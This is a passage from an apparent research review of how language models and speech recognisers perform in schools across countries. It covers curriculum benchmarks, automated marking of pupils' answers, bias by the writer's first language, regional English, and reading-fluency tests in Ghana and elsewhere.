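Models can also do badly on the syllabuses of rich, English-speaking countries. Williams (2026), in *Mainstream AI fails key Australia, NZ curriculum test*, reports on a benchmark of about 13,500 question-and-response pairs covering the national curricula of Australia and New Zealand and the state curricula of Victoria and Western Australia. None of seven leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed more than 41% of the test overall.

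The scores depended heavily on the type of question. On open questions like those a teacher might ask a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro reached 80%. Other questions required a model to interpret a curriculum entry, match it to a subject and year, or recall the content listed under it. Two of the seven models scored 0% on interpreting entries, and most scored below 17% on recalling content. Claude models more often declined to answer when they were unsure, while OpenAI's and Google's models usually gave a confident wrong answer.

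CurricuLLM, an Australian education technology company, carried out the research, as RNZ's *How well do U.S. based AI tools understand our curriculum?* (2026) confirms. It included its own product, which scored 89%. About 135 schools use that product, according to ADAPT's *Australian AI tutor CurricuLLM takes its personalised learning model into England*. IT Brief New Zealand's coverage of the company's launch in England repeats the comparison between 89% and 41%.

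The company had an obvious interest in that result, and the comparison was uneven. Its product bases answers on stored copies of the curriculum documents, while the other models had to answer from recall. An AI judge marked some of the answers, and human checks found it only about 80% accurate. The product scored 98% on open questions and Gemini scored 80%, but the judge's errors make that difference hard to interpret.

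The very low scores on curriculum entries are still believable. A code that identifies one learning outcome in Victoria is an arbitrary string of characters and probably appears on few web pages. A model cannot work it out from general knowledge the way it can work out the answer to a chemistry problem.

For the same reason, the Australian and Brazilian results do not contradict each other. The Brazilian examinations test chemistry, while the Australian benchmark mostly tests knowledge of official documents about teaching it. A model might do well on examinations and badly on curriculum documents in either country. The Australian result shows that a model can do badly even on a high-income country's syllabus. The company did not test any poorer country, so the result does not show whether the model would do worse on Ghana's or Nepal's.

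### Old versions and new ones

Many of the wrong answers in the Australian and New Zealand test came from older versions of the curriculum. All four curricula were under revision. New Zealand had gone almost 20 years without a full curriculum update until September 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Release of Years 0-10 curriculum marks education milestone* (2026). Teachers had all that time to publish lesson plans based on the old version, so web training data will contain far more of those than plans for the new one.

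A curriculum revision causes concept shift within a single country. New England Times' *Curriculum shake-up from maths to civics* (2026) lists fractions in Year 1 among the changes coming to Australian classrooms. A model's advice to leave fractions until later, correct last year, would be wrong under the new curriculum.

Naming the country and the date may not be enough to identify the right curriculum. New Zealand's schools must start using the new science and social sciences content in 2027, but they have until the start of 2029 to fully adopt the last subjects to be released, such as the arts (New Zealand Government, *Curriculum release dates confirmed for Years 0-10*, 2026). Until then, the right answer for an arts teacher may depend on the school. The government also plans to review each subject regularly, which would make each revision smaller but mean that models' answers keep going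 out of date.

Syllabus changes may cause less trouble in poorer countries. Acharya and colleagues list outdated syllabuses among the difficulties in Nepal's schools, and a model has more time to learn a syllabus that seldom changes. Nepal's problem is more likely to be that few people have published material based on the syllabus.

None of these studies used the same kinds of questions about syllabuses in rich and poor countries, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to income. Income probably matters less for standard science and mathematics, at least with large models, than for local history and culture, where scores depend on how much people have written about them. The difference between Brazil and Sri Lanka suggests that even for local history and culture, income is an imperfect guide to scores.

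A country's income may matter more when someone tries to fix a model's poor fit with a curriculum. CurricuLLM could build its product because it had digital curriculum documents. Its founder, Dan Hart, calls machine-readable curriculum data "public infrastructure". For *SinhalaMMLU*, more than 65% of the material came from PDF files, and four people spent two months extracting the questions by hand.

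## Marking pupils' written answers

A model that marks needs less local knowledge than one that teaches, because a teacher can give it the story, the question and even the right answer. It still has to work out what the pupil meant and whether that earns the mark. This is difficult for short-answer questions, which call for a few words to a few sentences, because a right answer can be worded in so many ways. Pupils can't get these questions right by eliminating options, as they can in multiple-choice tests, but teachers take far longer to mark them. Researchers have been trying to automate this marking for more than a decade.

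### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually judge an automatic marker by how often it agrees with people, but the raw percentage can be flattering. In a class where 90% of answers are right, a marker that accepts every answer agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each gave out the same number of each mark but assigned them to answers at random. For the marker that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

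When there are more than two possible marks, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of its size. A one-mark difference costs 1 and a two-mark difference costs 4. QWK is then 1 minus the total penalty divided by the total expected by chance. In this invented example, two people mark the same 100 answers:

| | Second marker: wrong | Second marker: partly correct | Second marker: correct |
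|---|---|---|---|
| First marker: wrong | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| First marker: partly correct | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| First marker: correct | 1 | 5 | 44 |

They differ by one mark on 16 answers and by two marks on 2, for a total penalty of 16 + 8 = 24. If they gave out the same marks at random, they would differ by one mark on 32 answers and by two on 30, for a penalty of 32 + 120 = 152. QWK is therefore 1 − 24/152, or 0.84.

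A marker can have a high quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) even if it mismarks every partly correct answer. For example, if 30 of 100 answers are wrong, 10 are partly correct and 60 are correct, a marker that gives full marks to all 10 partly correct answers and marks the rest accurately has a QWK of 0.94.

### Why earlier markers failed on new questions

A 2021 US contest in marking fourth and eighth graders' answers to reading questions prompted early worries about domain shift. *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a briefing for the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), describes the contest's two parts. In one, teams marked new answers to 20 questions for which they already had thousands of marked answers. In the other, they marked answers to two questions that were not in the training data. The two parts had different winners.

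*Automated Scoring for Reading Comprehension via In-context BERT Tuning* (Fernandez, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes one winner on the familiar questions, a fine-tuned version of Google's 110-million-parameter language model BERT. Along with each answer, the model received the question and a sample of other pupils' answers with their marks. In the team's own tests, it reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.841, compared with 0.878 between two human markers.

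The same tests suggest why such a marker would struggle with a new question. A simpler version given only the pupil's answer scored 0.828, and adding the story and the question did not change the score. The winning version never received the story, which was usually too long for BERT. The model had learned what good answers to each question tend to look like but, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, had not learned to understand what the answers were about. On one question whose mistakes they examined, it missed unusual right answers, accepted wrong answers that resembled right ones, and failed to catch answers about the wrong character.

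A new question causes concept shift for a marker like this. The answer "Because the river was flooding" may be right for one question about a story and wrong for the next, and a marker that ignores the story cannot determine which. New questions also lack the marked examples that the winning entry relied on.

The evidence for the size of the fall is limited. Henkel and colleagues cite private correspondence for the drop from 0.84 to below 0.50 and don't give the exact lower figure. If the test was the contest's set of new questions, it covered only two questions, with 420 and 539 answers, according to the contest's online repository, NAEP-AS-Challenge's *reading-prediction*. But other teams' models also did worse on new questions. The best entries for new questions matched human marks only about half the time, while the best entry for familiar questions matched them 88.8% of the time, according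 to The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo-grader*.

Researchers have fine-tuned a model to mark answers in Bangla. Fine-tuning can suit an examination board that reuses its questions, but a teacher who writes new questions every week can't collect thousands of marked answers to each one.

### 1,068 answers from Ghana

GPT-4 seemed to remove that obstacle, because it could read the story and follow written instructions without further training. The 2023 Ghana study was an early test of whether this worked for pupils unlike those in most of its training data. Henkel and colleagues worked with Rising Academies, which runs and supports schools in Ghana, and assessed 162 pupils. Thirty-two could not yet read and did not take the comprehension test. The other 130 silently read a 400-word story and answered six questions in writing, and 48 of them also read a second story and answered questions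 aloud.

This produced 768 written answers and 300 spoken ones. People transcribed them all, so GPT-4 did not have to read handwriting or interpret recordings. Two people then marked each answer twice, first as right or wrong and then as wrong, partly correct or correct. The lead author also marked the answers and settled disagreements between the other two.

The instructions to GPT-4 were simple enough for a teacher to write. They explained that pupils had read a story and answered questions about it, and told the model to reply "1" for a right answer and "0" for a wrong one. For three marks, they added a sentence defining each. The researchers tried this with and without a marked example of each kind of answer, using both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5:

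| Marker | Two marks (kappa) | Three marks (QWK) | Partly correct answers recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.76 | 0.77 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.76 | 0.78 | 10 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.86 | 0.88 | 49 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.89 | 0.92 | 39 |
| Human markers | 0.96 | 0.91 | not reported |

When given examples, GPT-4 slightly exceeded the human figure on three marks but fell clearly short on two. Given the share of right answers, a kappa of 0.89 means GPT-4 disagreed with the reference mark on about 50 of the 1,068 answers, while a kappa of 0.96 would mean about 20.

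The three-mark result also looks better than it is. GPT-4 recognised only 39% of the partly correct answers, and only 39% of the answers it labelled partly correct actually were. These errors barely lowered QWK because partly correct answers were uncommon and most of the errors were by a single mark. GPT-3.5 without examples recognised more of the partly correct answers, but only because it applied that label so often, usually wrongly.

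The comparison between GPT-4 and human raters is also less clear than it looks in the table. The paper describes the human figure as agreement between raters, but also says the usual benchmark is one rater's agreement with the reference marks. If the figure compares two individual raters, the comparison favours GPT-4, because GPT-4 is measured against a majority vote, which is less erratic than one person's marks. If it compares each rater with the reference, the comparison favours the humans, because their own votes helped to set the reference.

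Nearly all of GPT-4's two-mark errors were right answers marked wrong. It caught 99% of the wrong answers but accepted only 92% of the right ones, so it rejected roughly 56 right answers and accepted about 4 wrong ones. If a teacher used it to find pupils who had misunderstood the story, about one in eight of the answers it rejected would be right. We would expect this harshness if GPT-4 had trouble with unfamiliar English, but also if it was simply strict, in which case it would show the same pattern with American pupils.

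Henkel and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark the answers a second time, with its randomness setting at zero, and seven answers received a different mark. This is more consistent than most human markers would be, though the differences could still matter to the pupils affected.

The study covers one country, one language and mostly questions whose answers are stated in the story. The researchers say they do not know how GPT-4 would do on harder questions or more detailed mark schemes. They chose the best prompt using the same answers they used to calculate its reported score, so that score is slightly optimistic. GPT-4 cannot have seen the pupils' answers in training, because they were not public, but it may have seen the stories and questions, which came from the published part of a 2016 international test.

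### A reference point from British examinations

The Ghana study had no matched group of American pupils, so GPT-4's agreement of 0.89 might be lower than it would have been with them, or about the same. The closest substitute is a recent test in a high-income country. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark it, and ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

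The table shows the best model's average agreement with the two examiners and the examiners' agreement with each other. The last column estimates how well a marker that made no errors would agree with them. Such a marker would agree with each examiner better than the examiners agree with each other, because only one examiner's errors would reduce the agreement. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, its agreement with each examiner would be the square root of the examiners' agreement with each other.

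| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners (QWK) | Examiners with each other (QWK) | Ideal marker (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The best models were therefore more consistent than a single examiner in each subject, but still short of ideal. Fox and colleagues chose the best of many models after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its performance, and the English figures come from only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers, and they present automated marking as a cost-effective option for schools.

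GPT-4 scored 0.07 below the human figure on the simpler Ghanaian task, while the best models in the British test scored above the examiners. This difference should not be attributed to domain shift, because the British test used models released years later and took individual examiners rather than a majority vote as its reference. A QWK of 0.92 in Ghana also doesn't show that GPT-4 marked Ghanaian pupils better than newer models mark British ones. Within the British test, the examiners' own agreement ranged from 0.65 in English to 0.84 in mathematics, so the task alone can change the figure by more than most of the gaps considered here.

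Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, depending on the model, and several cheap models did about as well as expensive ones, so cost is less of a concern. The choice of model still matters for essays. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model that a school or ministry could run on its own hardware, was one of the two harshest markers of English.

About 15% of the British answers, and 44% of those in mathematics, included handwriting, which the models read from images. But the pupils wrote on a screen, which recorded each stroke cleanly. A phone photograph of pencil writing in an exercise book would be harder to read, and neither the British nor the Ghanaian study tested models on such photographs.

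### Mathematics answers typed on phones

Later evidence from Africa comes from Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that researchers have also tested in a Ghanaian trial. *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) presents AMMORE, a dataset of about 53,000 answers that 2,508 people sent to Rori from home in early 2024. The questions cover number and algebra for grades 6 to 9. Most users were in Nigeria, Ghana or South Africa and between 10 and 30 years old, so many had probably left middle school long before.

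Rori had rules for interpreting typed answers, but people wrote answers in such varied ways that the rules sometimes failed to accept correct ones. For example, one question asked for the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15. The expected answer was 2, and the rules rejected "2/15". Two maths educators found 1,186 correct answers that the rules had not accepted. The paper puts this at about 1% of answers, but it is 2.2% of the 53,031 in the dataset. The paper also reports that the rules accepted no wrong answers, but the educators inspected only answers that the rules had not accepted, so they could not have found any.

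The researchers selected 4,463 answers that needed some interpretation and compared ways of marking them. Checking whether an answer was identical to the expected one gave the right result 79% of the time. A set of rules that converted answers to a standard form was right 96% of the time. GPT-4 scored 94% without examples and 93% with them, both below the rules. When told to reason step by step, it scored 97%, a gain over the rules of about one percentage point, or some 45 answers.

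GPT-4's reasoning also caused errors. One question asked for the value of the 7 in 4,170,348, and the pupil correctly chose 70,000. Although the prompt included the right answer, GPT-4 worked out its own, 700,000, and marked the pupil wrong. Another pupil answered 3² + 3¹ with "=6+6 =12". The human markers accepted the 12, but GPT-4 rejected it because the working was wrong. Many teachers would agree with GPT-4, so this is a disagreement about what deserves the mark rather than a failure to understand.

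A few marking errors can greatly change a tutor's estimate of what a pupil knows. Henkel and colleagues used Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard formula that updates the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill after each answer. With their settings, the estimate starts at 40%. After a correct first answer, it rises to 63% if the answer is marked right and falls to 26% if it is wrongly rejected. On a lesson about turning decimals into fractions, one user's final estimate was 13% when marking required an exact match and 91% when GPT-4 marked the same answers.

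Exact matching gave the wrong number of mastered lessons for 6.9% of users, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4 with reasoning. This comparison overstates what a language model would add in practice, because exact matching was the weakest method. The paper doesn't report this error rate for the rules that scored 96%, which a developer would more likely be using already. Several of the researchers work or consult for Rising Academies, which built Rori.

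AMMORE provides useful evidence about marking for these users, but little about domain shift. The answers contain few words, and the main difficulty was the many ways to type a fraction or an exponent on a phone, where American pupils have the same keyboards. This study also had no comparison group, and GPT-4's arithmetic errors were unrelated to where the pupil lived.

### The writer's first language

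If unfamiliar English causes marking errors, a model should make more of them when marking pupils who speak another language at home. Henkel and colleagues tested this in Ghana and found that GPT-4 wrongly marked 2 of the 144 answers from pupils who spoke English at home (1.4%) and 24 of the 924 from other pupils (2.6%). They found no statistically significant difference, but advised caution because there were only 26 errors in total.

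The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If both groups had the same error rate, we would expect three to four errors on the 144 answers, and would see two or fewer about a third of the time. But we would also expect two errors if the true error rate were nearly twice as high for pupils without English at home. A 95% interval for the gap runs from an error rate 2.4 percentage points lower for those pupils to one 2.8 points higher. This interval is too narrow because the 144 answers came from only 16 pupils.

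The count of 26 is puzzling because GPT-4's reported accuracy implies 50 to 60 errors on two marks and well over 100 on three. If the comparison left out half or more of the errors, the 26 it included may not represent the rest.

In the United States, the National Assessment Governing Board reports significant bias affecting English learners on some questions in a 2021 contest for automated marking of reading answers, but not in a later contest for mathematics. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) also mentions some evidence that machine and human marks agree less for English learners' answers. Neither source gives the size of the effect.

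A much larger study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test used for university admission. The essays covered eight topics, with 1,100 essays from first-language speakers of each of 11 languages. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 essays about two other topics, put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human markers did, with a QWK of 0.70.

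Unlike the US contest entries, this fine-tuned marker performed well on new questions, with a QWK between 0.68 and 0.73 on all eight topics. This is probably because TOEFL markers judge writing quality on one scale for every topic, whereas each short-answer question has its own right answer.

The model's scores varied with the writer's first language. The second column below shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's scores were above or below the average for essays that human markers put in the same band. The third shows how many of each group's essays the human markers put in the high band.

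| First language | Model's score offset | Essays in the high band (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0 |

These offsets affect which band an essay receives. Of the essays that human markers had put in the high band, the model put 80% of those by Hindi speakers in the same band, compared with 69% for Telugu speakers and 59% for Arabic speakers.

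Gayed cannot tell whether the model is biased or the essays differ in quality within each band. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data do not show where in that range an essay fell. The third column makes the second explanation more plausible, because a group with many strong writers will tend to have more essays near the top of each band, so even a fair marker would give it a positive offset. The offsets rank the languages almost exactly as the human marks do, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but a marker that favoured certain styles of English could produce the same ranking. Only the original scores or a fresh round of human marking would settle the question.

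The pattern does not follow national income. Japanese and Korean speakers had the lowest offsets, while Hindi speakers had one of the highest. The number of fine-tuning essays from each group does not explain it either, since Spanish and Korean speakers wrote almost the same number. It is unclear whether the much larger pretraining data played a part. The study included no African languages, and its writers were applying to foreign universities, so they are not typical of their countries' English writers.

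A model might also treat writers differently because it can infer who they are from their writing. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o predict from American pupils' essays whether the writers were native speakers of English. Its accuracy averaged about 82% over six topics. Most of the pupils were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right for 93% to 97% of the essays on five of the topics and 75% on the sixth. GPT-4o was more accurate than that only on the sixth topic, at 86%.

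Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the essays on a six-point scale. Among writers whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. This measure ignores direction, so it does not show whether non-native speakers' marks were too low or too high.

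The researchers conclude that bias is stronger when the model recognises a writer's language background. But GPT-4o guessed the writers' backgrounds and scored their essays in separate sessions, so its guesses cannot have changed the scores. A simpler explanation is that essays with many signs of second-language English are both easier to recognise and harder to score. Two-thirds of the non-native speakers also wrote about distance learning, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language from that of topic.

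A cleaner test would keep the content of an answer fixed and change only its English. Researchers could take correct answers from Ghanaian pupils, have teachers rewrite them in standard American English, and count how often the model's mark changed.

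## Regional English, accents and children's speech

Schools in Ghana, Nigeria and parts of India teach in English, but their English differs from the kind found in most training data. The spelling is mostly British, and some everyday words are local, such as the West African *cutlass*, a machete for clearing grass. Pupils also speak with accents that are rare in the recordings used to train speech recognisers.

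### American English as the default

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced language models' preference for American English from the training data to the models' answers. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour*. They compared American English only with British English, but schools in India and Nigeria inherited British conventions.

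All six of the pretraining collections studied favoured American English. American forms accounted for 73% to 87% of words that differ only in spelling between American and British English, and 61% to 75% of cases where the two use different words. A broader method, which compares how often phrases appear in American and British books, classed 72% to 80% of the text as American. In 21 public datasets for later training stages, 76% of the 28.9 million American or British forms found were American, rising to 81% in the datasets used to train models on human preferences and safety.

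The data under-represent British spelling, which hundreds of millions of people outside the United States and the United Kingdom learn at school. If only Americans and Britons wrote in English, these shares would be unremarkable, because the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom.

British spelling has little effect on tokenisation. GPT-4o's tokeniser needs an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones, a difference far smaller than the number of extra tokens Amharic needs. Models also assign slightly lower probabilities to British forms. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten open-weight models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had equal numbers of tokens, and every model assigned a lower probability to the British version. The ten were five models, each tested before and after post-training, and the gap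 was larger after post-training in all five.

They then asked models for 50-word answers to formal and informal questions, requesting either "English" or "British English". The table shows how many answers their method classed as American:

| Model | Formal, "English" (%) | Formal, "British English" (%) | Informal, "English" (%) | Informal, "British English" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
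| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |

Asking for British English greatly reduced the share of answers classed as American from the large models, but had little effect on the small ones, which are the ones a school could run offline. The remaining American share is probably overestimated, because the method classes every answer as either British or American, including answers that would be the same in both. In a check on news articles, it classed about 10% of the BBC's as American.

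These results concern what models write. A model that writes *color* by default may still accept *colour* from a pupil, and a teacher can quickly correct the spelling in a handout. All the models in the table are also old.

### Tests on Indian and Nigerian English

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English. The researchers had language models write conversations in American English and then rewrite them in each variety, following rules that linguists and native speakers had checked. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, identified the variety correctly about 70% of the time.

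Models often labelled Indian English as British and Philippine English as American. But every model averaged below 40% on Canadian English, even though Canada is a high-income country, so similarity to a dominant variety seems to matter more than income. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that misidentifies a user's English may misunderstand the request. An app built for Ghanaian schools can avoid most of that risk by naming the country in its instructions.

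In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to put multiple-choice questions into the grammar of six varieties of English, leaving the answer options unchanged. With Indian English grammar, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.5% on school science questions and from 71.5% to 68.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell more on both tests with the grammar of Singaporean English, a variety from a high-income country.

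Pan and colleagues emphasize that when software rewrote MMLU questions in Indian English, GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 9.2% of the questions it had answered correctly in American English. Those were about 6.6% of all the questions, but the overall score fell by only 2.7 points, so roughly another 4% must have changed from wrong to right. Many of the changes in both directions are probably ones that any rewording would cause, and the study did not test a rewording in American English for comparison. The 2.7-point drop is therefore a better estimate of the effect of Indian English than the 9.2% figure. Even so, real pupils' writing may cause a different drop, because the software uses rare grammatical features more often than speakers do.

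Models can also do better on the English of a poorer country. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, removed a slang expression from a sentence and asked seven small models to choose it from four options. The models averaged 54% on Indian expressions, such as *prepone* (to move an event to an earlier time), and 44% on Australian ones. Only 64 Indian expressions passed the researchers' screening, compared with 313 Australian ones, so the Indian set may have been easier.

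None of these tests covers Ghanaian English, and only Oh and colleagues include Nigerian English. Dilsiz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which leading models did worse on Nigerian English, particularly when paraphrasing and labelling emotions.

### Nigerian Pidgin

*NaijaS2ST* (2026) describes Nigerian Pidgin as a creole based on English. It is a different language from the standard English of Nigerian schools, but ChatGPT tends to confuse the two. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), linguists asked it to rewrite text in Nigerian English and got Pidgin. A teacher in Lagos who asked for a comprehension passage in Nigerian English could therefore get one in Pidgin, which would be no use for practising examination English.

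Local speakers may not want a model to imitate them. Oh and colleagues showed Nigerians two versions of a model's replies, one with the grammar that people use in conversation and one with only the features that linguists thought suitable for a model. The Nigerians preferred the second version in 91% of pairs. Indians preferred it in only 53%, though few preferred the conversational version.

*NaijaFacts* found that models lose less accuracy on factual questions in Pidgin than in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. Tone in Pidgin may be harder for them. *Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) gives the example "You don try well well", which means roughly "you have really tried". The phrase is congratulatory when someone becomes the first in the family to graduate, but sarcastic when a mechanic has damaged a customer's car. A tutor that misread a frustrated pupil's sarcasm as satisfaction might move on too soon.

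How often that happens is unknown. Okoye's pilot tested only GPT-5.5, on 16 examples, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026) reports that Pidgin speakers found a small Pidgin-language tutor understandable, but only 18 people responded, and the survey did not test whether anyone learned from it.

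### When local English counts as an error

A model that corrects writing tends to replace unusual wording with wording that is more probable in its training data. If most of that data is American, the model can change spelling (*programme* to *program*), vocabulary (*prepone* to *reschedule*) and grammar. It has no separate record of which unusual forms are mistakes and which are normal in Delhi.

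*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares light and heavier editing of an essay by a learner whose first language is Hindi. Light editing fixed real errors, such as "most of learners searches", and left the style mostly alone. Heavier editing also cut the repeated phrase "As we know", which is compatible with Indian English, and replaced literal expressions with more idiomatic ones. A pupil who saw only the edited version could not tell which changes corrected mistakes.

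Deducting marks for such phrases would be a case of concept shift, since an American examiner and an Indian one might give the same sentence different marks. But people within each country also disagree about many local usages. Plenty of Indian teachers would cross out *prepone*, and a Nigerian examiner may insist on British usage that few Nigerians follow in conversation. A marking tool therefore needs the examination board's own rules, because a general description of Indian or Nigerian English would not determine which forms earn the mark.

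*Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on writing, cites research finding that models favour standard academic English over the other varieties that multilingual pupils use. There is little evidence on how often this makes pupils lose marks that a local examiner would have given. The risk is greatest in composition, where the language itself earns marks, and much smaller in comprehension tests like the Ghanaian one, where markers ignored minor grammar and spelling mistakes.

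### Measuring speech and reading

Early reading tests are usually oral. An adult sits with each child for several minutes and notes the errors, which is why few education systems do it often. A speech recogniser could do part of this work, and researchers usually judge one by its word error rate (WER):

WER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the reference

Researchers often multiply the result by 100. It can exceed 100, because a transcript may contain many extra words.

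A recogniser's word error rate (WER) depends on whether its transcript is compared with what the pupil said or with the passage being read. In one Ghanaian recording, the passage was "he looked behind a large rock". The pupil said "he locked he looked behind a large rock", and a recogniser transcribed this as "he locked he looked behind a large rog". Compared with what the pupil said, the transcript has one error in eight words, a WER of 12.5%. Compared with the passage, it has two insertions and a substitution in six words, a WER of 50%. The first figure counts only the recogniser's mistakes, while the second also counts the pupil's.

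Reading tests usually report words correct per minute (WCPM):

WCPM = (words in the passage − reading errors) × 60 / seconds taken

A pupil who reads a 117-word passage in 65 seconds with eight errors scores about 101.

### The Ghana reading experiments

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, tested speech recognisers on recordings of the pupils from the Ghana marking study reading aloud. They used Whisper V2 without fine-tuning. OpenAI trained this free model on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts. For comparison, they also ran it on recordings of American children that the University of Colorado collected in 2003.

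| | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 60 | 45 |
| Reported ages | 13 to 18 | about 8 to 12 |
| How the researchers chose them | Audio quality and completeness | A mix of ages and abilities |
| Whisper V2's WER | 13.5 | 10.2 |

Unlike the Ghanaian marking study, this one has a comparison group in a high-income country, but the groups differ in more than accent. The Ghanaian pupils were older, and older pupils' voices are closer to the adult speech that recognisers handle best. The paper gives their ages as 13 to 18, although the marking study gives 9 to 18 for the same 162 pupils. The researchers also picked the clearest Ghanaian recordings. Both differences would make the Ghanaian speech easier to transcribe and hide some of the effect of accent. Classroom noise would have made transcription harder, and Henkel and colleagues think it may explain part of the gap.

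The speaking task may also have differed. The paper describes the American recordings as children retelling stories in their own words, but its printed example is of a child reading aloud. The 3.3-point gap is also imprecise. Individual recordings ranged from 1.7 to 29.2 in Ghana and from 0 to 31 in the United States, which implies a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points.

The accent effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points. Whisper's WER varies by far more than that between collections of children's speech from rich countries. Henkel and colleagues cite earlier results of 12.7, 25.0 and 73.7 for the same model on three standard collections. The result for Ghana is good by comparison, at least for clear recordings of older pupils.

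In a further experiment, they calculated reading scores automatically by comparing Whisper's transcript with the passage. The automated scores averaged 110 WCPM and the human scores 113. The two correlated at 0.96 and differed by an average of 5 WCPM per pupil.

### Why silent corrections matter

Whisper sometimes wrote down the correct word when a pupil had misread it. Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASR In Literacy* that recognisers like Whisper learn from tidied transcripts, so they learn to leave out repetitions and false starts. These recognisers also use the surrounding words to resolve unclear sounds. If a child reads "the cat sit on the mat", the model may write *sat* because that word fits the sentence. This is helpful in subtitles, but in a reading test it removes the mistake the teacher needs to know about.

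The average score can still look right, because the recogniser also mishears words that pupils read properly, which lowers the score. Suppose a pupil reads 100 words in a minute and misreads eight, for a true score of 92. The recogniser corrects five of the eight and mishears eight words that the pupil read properly. It therefore counts 11 errors and gives a score of 89, which is only three too low, the same as the difference between the averages in Ghana. But the pupil can read eight of the 11 words it reports as errors, and it has missed five words that the pupil can't read.

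The correlation of 0.96 does not rule this out. Both scores use the same passage and the same reading time, so a fast reader gets a high score from both methods however well either one counts errors. For example, suppose pupils' reading speeds have a standard deviation of 25 words per minute, and errors lower each score by an amount with a standard deviation of 4. Even if the two methods' error counts were unrelated, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.98 and typically differ by 4 or 5 WCPM. The Ghanaian results are good evidence that a machine can rank pupils by fluency, but testing whether it can find the words a pupil misreads would require comparing the two sets of errors word by word.

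An average difference of 5 WCPM is also small for pupils who read 113 words a minute, but it would be a quarter of the score for a child who reads 20. The experiment probably included few readers that slow, since the researchers chose recordings in which the pupil had completed the story.

The problem is worse when a recogniser has less context or the test needs more detail. *ASR In Literacy* concludes that current models can transcribe a child retelling a story well, and passage reading moderately well if developers take care to preserve errors. They do worse on single words and worst on letter sounds. Instead of transcribing freely, a system can check for a known target. *KIRA* (2026), a reading screening system, does both. One model transcribes the words, while another transcribes the individual sounds and compares them with those the passage requires. If the second model can decode less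 than 60% of a word, the system leaves that word out of its sound analysis instead of counting it as an error.

### Letters and words in isiXhosa

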